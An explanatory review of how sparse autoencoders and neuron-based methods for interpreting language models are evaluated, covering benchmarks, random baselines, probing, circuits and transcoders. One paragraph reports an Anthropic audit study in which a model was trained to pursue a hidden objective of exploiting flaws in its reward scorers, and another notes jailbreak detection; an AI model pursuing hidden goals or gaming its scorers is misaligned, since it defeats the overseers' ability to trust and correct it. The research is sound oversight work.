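It helps to ask three separate questions about a dictionary: whether its features reproduce the model's behaviour, whether each one means a single thing, and whether they are useful for a task. A dictionary can do well on one and fail another. For example, splitting every coordinate of an activation by sign reproduces the activation exactly, but the resulting features mean nothing to a reader. A feature can also have a clear meaning but play no part in what the model does, and an accurate, readable dictionary can still do a practical job worse than a tool that needs less compute. Many of the harshest tests were run by people who had built SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, helped develop gated and JumpReLU SAEs and co-authored several of the critical studies below.

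### A task with known features

Nobody knows the underlying features of a whole language model, but on a narrow task researchers can come close. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the sentences in which Alice hands a snack to Bob, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out how GPT-2 small completes them. Three facts describe such a sentence: which name occurs twice, which name is the answer, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these facts. In its simplest form, the direction for "the answer is Bob" is the average activation over all sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. The dictionary then approximates an activation as

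$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}.$$

To change the answer from Bob to Vanessa, the researchers subtracted Bob's direction and added Vanessa's. Sums of these supervised directions reproduced the model's behaviour on the task very well, and the edits changed it as intended, so the supervised dictionary shows what a good dictionary could achieve here. The researchers then tried to make the same edits with a few SAE features. The SAEs had interpretable features for the task, but these controlled the model less well than the supervised directions.

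Makelov and colleagues traced this to two defects. When an activation contained two facts and one affected it slightly more, the SAE tended to learn features for that fact and miss the other. The SAE could also split a fact with only two possible values, such as the order of the names, across many narrow features.

Makelov soon reported a more favourable result in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. (IOI, short for indirect object identification, is the usual name for the Alice and Bob task.) The earlier shortfall was therefore not a fixed limit. But both studies concern one task in one small model, and the researchers knew in advance which facts to look for.

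### Eight measures instead of one

Most papers on new SAE designs had compared reconstruction error at a given L0. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs that improve on such measures are also better in other ways. They trained more than 200 SAEs of different designs and scored them in eight ways.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | Sparsity, reconstruction error, and how much the model's predictions suffer from the reconstruction |
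| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's explanation to pick out the texts that activate it |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature fails to activate because a specific one has taken over |
| Sparse probing | How well a few features can classify texts by a known concept |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others |
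| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one concept damages only the classifier for that concept |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features for gender stops a biased classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |

SAEs that scored better on the core metrics did not reliably score better on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, separated concepts better despite weaker reconstruction. The many small gains in reconstruction during 2024 are therefore weak evidence that dictionaries became more useful.

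*SAEBench* also provides an argument in defense of SAEs. If a newer design separates concepts much better than an older one, it may not share the older one's failures. But the benchmark mainly compares SAEs with one another, so the best SAE in it could still perform worse than a different kind of method.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

An SAE might have readable features because of patterns in the text, whatever the language model has learned. Bricken and colleagues had checked for this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model, and found that the features became much harder to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (An earlier version of their study had the title *Sparse Autoencoders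 Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.)

The researchers compared each trained model with three untrained versions. The first was the model before any training. The second had random weights, with the same mean and variance in each matrix as the trained weights. The third was randomized in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

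For each version, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as dimensions. They drew 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B explain them. To score an explanation, they marked some tokens in a text and asked the same model whether the feature had activated on them. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

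In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The usual measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. The comparison cannot include the share of loss recovered, because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE, so the measure has no meaning for it.

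Random weights may preserve structure that was already in the text. Suppose the vectors that enter a layer are sparse sums $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds a few active strengths, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which is a sum of the same few items with new directions. Language is full of sparse items, since most words are rare, so an SAE could find them even after a random layer. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in small experiments that random networks make their inputs look sparser than before. They did not settle which effect explains the results in transformers.

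The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over distinct tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

A feature that responds only to the token "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models, it generally stayed lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since the noise control's features also had high entropy.

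Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can find more in a trained model than in a random one. They cite work on chess by Karvonen and others, in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from the trained model. Their own result weakens the average explanation score as evidence, because a high average is compatible with features that only identify words. A claim that the model learned a particular feature therefore needs other support, such as an intervention.

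*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a normally trained language model but left part of the SAE, such as the feature directions, at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. In the same study, SAEs trained on artificial data explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. Conjecture had recovered nearly all of them in 2022, though on simpler artificial data. The similar scores of partly random and fully trained SAEs could mean that trained SAEs have learned little, or that the tests are so easy that poor SAEs also do well. Either way, an SAE's scores are hard to interpret without a random baseline for comparison.

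### Different dictionaries from the same data

If an SAE discovered a model's underlying features, a second SAE with a different random start should discover mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained SAEs on the same language model and the same text in the same order, changing only the SAEs' starting weights, then paired the features of the dictionaries by similarity. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other dictionary. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more features across random starts than TopK SAEs did, even at the same L0.

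Unmatched features could be real even when the overlap is small. Suppose the MLP had 500,000 underlying features and each dictionary had room for a random 131,000 of them. Two dictionaries would then share only about 26% of their features, even though all of the features were real. In practice, training favours common features rather than selecting at random, so the overlap would probably be larger.

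Other evidence also suggests that the features are not basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second, smaller SAE on the feature directions of the first. It often split a feature into parts that made sense, such as splitting a feature for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. They also moved features from large dictionaries into small ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionary had been missing information. Others could only replace features that the small dictionary already had. A larger dictionary is thus more complete, but its features are not necessarily simpler, and no size they tried gave a complete set of indivisible features.

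Some researchers think better training can fix this instability. Song and colleagues (2025) argued that the field should make consistency between runs a priority. With a suitable choice of design and settings, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs on language-model activations. An average can hide many poor matches, so this does not directly contradict the 30%. Paulo and Belrose concluded more modestly that an SAE's dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, and that one should not treat it as the list of features the model really uses. That reading seems safer, though how useful the division is depends on the task.

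### Detecting concepts that are already known

Researchers usually detect a known concept with a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations for texts with and without the concept. They can instead train a classifier on the few SAE features whose strengths differ most between the two groups of texts. A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has to learn a weight for each of 3,584 numbers, so with few examples it could easily fit chance patterns in the data. A probe that uses only a handful of features might do better if those features correspond to real concepts.

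In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions where classifiers that use sparse autoencoder features outperform standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They used 113 classification datasets and the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. Besides ordinary conditions, they tested very small training sets, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts.

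"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether SAE probes help when someone has to choose a probing method in practice. For each of 113 datasets, the researchers picked the method that did best on held-out examples and then measured it on new ones, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. An SAE probe sometimes won, but including SAE probes did not consistently improve the final results. This is a stricter test than counting wins, because with so many datasets and several methods, any method will win a few by luck. SAEs also seemed good at exposing misleading patterns and faulty labels in the datasets, but simple methods could do much the same.

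In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task closer to safety work in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, and wanted a detector that would also work on unfamiliar kinds of requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were close to perfect even on the unfamiliar kinds. A single SAE feature was much worse. A probe using about 20 SAE features fit the training data and did well on new requests of the same kinds, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

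A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also generalised worse than one trained on the original activation, which suggests that some information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error. Another possible cause was that the SAEs had been trained mostly on non-chat text. Training them on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues noted that their comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. By looking at SAE features, they had found and removed misleading patterns in their dataset that the linear probes might otherwise have relied on. They thought they could probably have found these patterns in other ways. After these results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority, but it kept using them as one tool among others and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

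There was a similar dispute over steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods for steering and concept detection on Gemma 2. Prompting worked best for steering, and the best methods for detection included one that uses only the difference between two average activations. SAEs were not competitive on either task. Arad and colleagues replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that researchers had been choosing features by the text that activates them, although steering depends on how a feature affects the output. Choosing features by that effect made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods trained on labelled data. This is a strong reply about steering, but it does not address the detection results.

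### Discovering concepts that nobody has named

The broadest defence of SAEs is that comparisons with supervised probes test them on the wrong task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone who tests a probe for harmful intent already knows the concept and has labelled examples of it. A method trained on those labels has a natural advantage over a dictionary trained without them. If nobody knows which concept matters, there are no labels for training a probe, but a dictionary still supplies a list of candidates.

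Movva, Peng and colleagues had built HypotheSAEs on this idea. It trains an SAE on vectors that summarise whole texts, then finds which features predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines attracted more clicks. A language model turns these features into hypotheses that people can test. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods, and it used much less computation than methods in which language models read the texts directly.

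In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. They then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, and the team without access failed. The successful teams could use SAEs, but they could also search the training data, so the result does not show how much the SAEs contributed to the discovery.

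Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing most of the results it explains, though it explains them well. It also changes what a fair test of an SAE would be. Other discovery methods, such as clustering similar texts or asking a language model to read them, take less compute, so an SAE would have to find something important that they miss.

### Whether neurons needed replacing

All these tests compare SAEs with other methods or with random baselines. The reason for building a dictionary was that neurons seemed too mixed to interpret, and in 2026 researchers challenged that premise too. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons,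 published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he called a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons already have one main job.

Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image model. One of its neurons responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate the neuron, whereas round shapes inhibit it.

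Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1. When he and others first studied the model, almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he could interpret 99% to 100% of them. This supports his view that poor learning in deep layers had caused much of the difficulty in interpreting neurons. He then varied the model's size by a factor of 300. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, smaller models should have more neurons that combine unrelated things. Instead, he found that neurons in smaller models represented broader concepts. For example, a small model had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars.

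He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's original meaning extends to related ones during training. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond to "iy" and "do it yourself", but not to "diy", would call it polysemantic.

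For language models, his headline figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The word "pole" matters here. A neuron in a Qwen model multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, and $g$ and $u$ are learned vectors. The product can be positive or negative, and the two signs are the neuron's two poles. A neuron that responds to one topic with positive values and to an unrelated topic with negative ones therefore counts as two poles with one job each.

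Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 90% directly with Cammarata's figure for OpenAI's 2023 project, because the models, tools and standards are all different. In that project, about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. A recount on GPT-2 XL removes the difference in models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. Because the model has not changed since 2019, the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard.

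According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His main objection was that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and he thought several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on the definition, especially on whether weak activations count. His Donald Trump neuron, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Cammarata considers the exact percentage less important than why certain things share a neuron.

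The choice of standard has practical consequences. "iy" and "do it yourself" may well belong together when the aim is to understand how a network learned, but a user monitoring the network would be misled by the label "iy", which omits half of what the neuron does. Nanda also doubts that an explanation of a neuron's usual role can be complete. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might mean something quite different, even dangerous, in combination with a neuron for socks.

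Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, warns against treating superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing. Each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so those vectors have to overlap, however clear the neurons' meanings are. Reading the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues and most later teams trained their SAEs, therefore still requires a way to separate overlapping directions.

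### The technical paper and its tests

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion Cammarata had promised for his essay. In each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert MLPs to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's performance. The overall figure may conceal larger declines in particular abilities.

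They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by function, tracing which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic. Its clearest results are for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, where short descriptions also fit best.

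AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested. Given only a neuron's description, a language model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which the neuron fires. When the neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage, again for strong activations. This test resembles one that Bills and colleagues found too expensive for regular use in 2023, and it is better evidence than a correlation because it measures the effect on the model. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

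Even with 95% accuracy, a description can be wrong most of the times it predicts that a neuron fires. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and that the description gives the wrong answer for 5% of passages in which it fires and 5% of those in which it doesn't. Among a thousand passages, the description would flag about 50 in which the neuron doesn't fire and would almost always flag the one in which it does, so only about one flag in 50 would be right. Random text also contains few near misses, such as passages about a related subject, which would show whether a description is too broad.

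The results may also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous reply to the paper, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the results come from and would like to see the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron's description could hold up well on ordinary text but fail in unfamiliar situations, which safety researchers care about most.

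Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached partly similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

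In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their meaning detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had also fallen short of such classifiers. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Using them also avoids the need to train a dictionary. However, none of these studies compares neurons with the best SAEs on all three questions, and the strongest claims come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The evidence justifies testing neurons as a baseline before training a dictionary, but it doesn't yet show that dictionaries are unnecessary.

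### Reading activations as text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, use neither neurons nor dictionary features as units. One language model receives an activation and describes it in ordinary words. A second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The structure is the same as an SAE's, with text in place of the list of feature strengths.

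Text can express combinations that no dictionary has a feature for, and it can name a person who is mentioned too rarely for a dictionary to include. The reader also doesn't have to work out what a feature means from examples. But the reward depends on the reconstruction, not on whether the description is true. A description could include invented details that don't harm the reconstruction, or the two models could come to use some words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand. People therefore need to check descriptions against facts they can establish independently.

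In an online comment, Pranav Viswanath described an informal experiment that shows what such a check might look like. He added part of a concept's direction to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and then asked the model about it. Because he had added the concept himself, he knew the right answer. The concept never appeared in the model's answers, but it appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output almost every time. This was one person's unreviewed test, and an added direction may be easier to read than what a model computes on its own.

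Text descriptions are also hard to connect with one another. An SAE feature has a numerical strength and a direction vector, so one can calculate how much it contributes to something later in the model, but a sentence about an activation doesn't provide the numbers for this calculation.

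## From single features to circuits: feature graphs and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activation at one point. Suppose it has a feature for plural subjects that is active when the text is "The parents". Researchers can learn from the dictionary what the model represents there, but not which earlier features turned this one on, or whether it is the reason the model continues with "are" instead of "is". To explain how the model computes its answer, they have to connect features in different layers. They can do this because each feature has a strength and a direction, which are numbers they can follow through the rest of the model's arithmetic.

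### Estimating each feature's effect

Cunningham and colleagues had patched features in one layer to see how the prediction changed. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built graphs of features that run through the whole model. They trained SAEs on the token embeddings of Pythia-70M and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE splits an activation into its features and a remainder:

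$$x = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction, $b$ a bias and $\varepsilon$ the reconstruction error. Since the two sides are equal, the researchers can substitute the right-hand side for $x$ without changing the model's output. The strengths and errors then become steps in the model's computation, and one can ask how the output would change if one of them had a different value.

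To measure this, Marks and colleagues compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They summarise the output in a single number $m$, here $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The indirect effect of a feature with strength $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

This means running the model on "The teacher" with the feature set to its strength on "The teachers", and measuring how far $m$ moves. An exact measurement takes a separate run for each feature, and nearly 1,900 features are active on an average token across all the Pythia SAEs. Marks and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation called attribution patching:

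$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

This estimate multiplies a slope by a change in the feature's strength, like the estimates Templeton and colleagues used to find relevant features in Claude. If a plural feature's strength goes from 0 to 4 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 1.2, which would make "are" about 3.3 times as likely relative to "is". Estimating the effects of all features at once takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that finds slopes during training.

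The approximation fails when the slope at the starting point differs greatly from the average slope over the full change. Suppose $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and $a$ rises from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They switched to integrated gradients, a slower method that averages the slope at ten points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 at seven of the ten points, so the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$.

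The researchers keep every feature whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. They filter reconstruction errors the same way, so a graph can contain error nodes, which have no interpretation but may carry information that the model's output depends on. To estimate the effect of an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, they multiply the slope of $m$ with respect to $d$ by the slope of $d$ with respect to $u$ and by the change in $u$. For edges that connect one layer's residual stream to the next, they subtract the effects that pass through the attention and MLP nodes in between, which would otherwise be counted twice.

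### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the verb must agree with its subject. The simplest is "The parents", followed by "is" or "are". A harder one is "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". In the 2025 conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they added Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

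To find out how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ explains, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every node at its average. They call this ratio faithfulness, although it only compares outputs, so a circuit could score well without reaching the answer in the way the model does. They also left out roughly the first third of each circuit, because features in the early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

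About 100 feature nodes were enough to explain most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 were enough in Gemma 2 2B. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took around 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison favors features because their graphs also include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, while a feature node is a single number. When the researchers removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance dropped severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less. The graphs therefore depend on information that the dictionaries do not capture, at least in the residual stream.

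A good circuit should also be complete, meaning that the model fails without it. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the models' ability to do the task, even with all the error nodes in place. Getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. This result is easier to interpret than the faithfulness score, because here the error nodes could only have helped the model keep working.

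For the sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues drew smaller circuits that a person could read, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Both circuits had two pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and later features promote verbs that match. In the other, features that recognise the clause's boundaries help carry this information to the clause's end, just before the verb. Gemma also had features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number. Each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

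Marks and colleagues also built circuits without choosing the behaviour first. They grouped passages by the model's internal state as it made a confident, correct prediction, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the next word was always "to". The circuit contained two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and one for objects, as in "They asked us to". Someone looking only at the passages would probably have assumed a single mechanism. But they had no systematic way to evaluate these circuits.

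### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

In the same paper, Marks and colleagues used a circuit to correct a biased classifier. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies from the public dataset Bias in Bios. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well by recognising profession or gender.

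The circuit for the classifier's decisions had 67 features. The researchers read examples of the text that activated each one and the tokens it promoted, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession. They set these to zero, a procedure they named SHIFT, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Marks and colleagues reported the results below in 2024.

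| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Guessing gender would give 50% accuracy. SHIFT came close to this without any labels that separated gender from profession. The researchers could not interpret the neurons, so they used the balanced labels to choose which 55 to remove. Despite this advantage, removing the neurons worked much less well than SHIFT.

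This is among the clearest early examples of SAE features being useful, but the task was easy. According to the online post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, features tied to specific tokens would have been enough. Many of the circuit's features simply detect gendered pronouns or names, which is consistent with this criticism. The post attributes the problem to the dataset rather than to SHIFT, which might also work on subtler biases. The researchers had also built the bias into the training data, so they could judge the features more easily than an auditor who did not know what the bias was.

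### Why edges through an MLP are hard to generalise

An edge in one of these graphs describes the model's behavior on the prompts used to compute it. Researchers also want to know how two features are connected in general, so they can predict what the model will do with text they haven't tried. SAEs make this difficult when the path between the features goes through an MLP.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain the problem. Let $z$ be the strength of a feature before the MLP, $z'$ the strength of one after it, and $y$ the MLP's activation. The usual estimate of the first feature's contribution to the second is

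$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last slope depends on which neurons are on, which in turn depends on everything else in the input. Suppose one feature responds to Polish surnames with strength $p$, another feature has strength $q$, and a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$. At $p = 0.5$, the neuron is off when $q = 0$, so a small increase in $p$ has no effect. When $q = 1$, the neuron is on and the same increase passes through in full. The edge from the surname feature is therefore zero on one prompt and strong on another.

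An SAE feature usually depends on many neurons, each with its own threshold. Testing one prompt might show that the Polish surname feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames also activate it or whether Polish ones always do. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure but loses information about any particular prompt.

### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder avoids this by learning to do the MLP's job. Its encoder reads the vector $x$ that enters the MLP, and its decoder predicts the vector that comes out:

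$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_d f + b_d.$$

It has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1.$$

The result is a wider MLP in which few neurons are active on each token. Others, including Anthropic researchers, had suggested the idea earlier, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study it in detail.

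With transcoders in place of the MLPs, features connect through additions and dot products. Each active feature $i$ in an early layer adds $f_i d_i$ to the residual stream. A feature $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its detector $w_j$, a row of the encoder matrix. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to the reading of feature $j$ on the same token is therefore

$$f_i \times (d_i \cdot w_j).$$

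The strength $f_i$ changes with the prompt, but the dot product $d_i \cdot w_j$ depends only on the trained weights, so a researcher can compute it for every pair of features without running the model. For example, if $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w_j = (1, 0.5)$, the dot product is 1. Feature $i$ then adds 3 to the reading on a token where its strength is 3, and 0.2 where its strength is 0.2.

The formula covers only the direct path, not paths through the layers in between. It gives a contribution to feature $j$'s value before the ReLU, so other features may still keep $j$ off. A large dot product also matters little if feature $i$ is never active when $j$ could be. The weights belong to the transcoder, so they describe the MLP's general behaviour only if the transcoder approximates it well.

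Contributions can also come from earlier tokens, through attention. A head $h$ multiplies the source token's vector $x_s$ by a fixed matrix $W_h$ and scales the result by the attention score $A_{ts}$, the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$. Its contribution to feature $j$ is

$$A_{ts}\,\big(W_h^{T} w_j\big) \cdot x_s.$$

The vector $W_h^{T} w_j$ acts as a detector for feature $j$ at the earlier token, so the search can continue from there. Dunefsky and colleagues start from a feature or an output, keep only the strongest contributions to it, and repeat this for each contribution they keep. They take the attention scores as given, so their circuits do not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another.

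### Reading features without seeing the text

To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what features of GPT-2 small respond to from the circuits and weights alone, without reading the prompts or any other text that activates the features. For features in the first layers, they computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate the feature directly. The top tokens for one feature were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

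One of their targets was feature 355 in layer 8. On a prompt that activated it strongly, the circuit led back to features for a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening parenthesis a few tokens earlier. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in lists of citations. They then read the text, which contained citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because the guess could have been wrong, this is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of examples they had already read, but there are only a handful of such studies.

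Dunefsky and colleagues also returned to a circuit that Michael Hanna and colleagues had analysed in 2023. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to complete the second year with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 10 was important and had studied its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 versions of the prompt, from 1700 to 1799, through a transcoder for that layer. The features that varied most across the prompts responded to years in a certain range and promoted later years. Their inputs came through an attention head in layer 9, as in the earlier analysis.

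The researchers then kept only the features or neurons that varied most and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 of each, the features reproduced the behaviour better than the neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, apparently because it promoted all the years about equally, and they also reported results without it. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP, so it gives a simpler account of most of the computation but not all of it.

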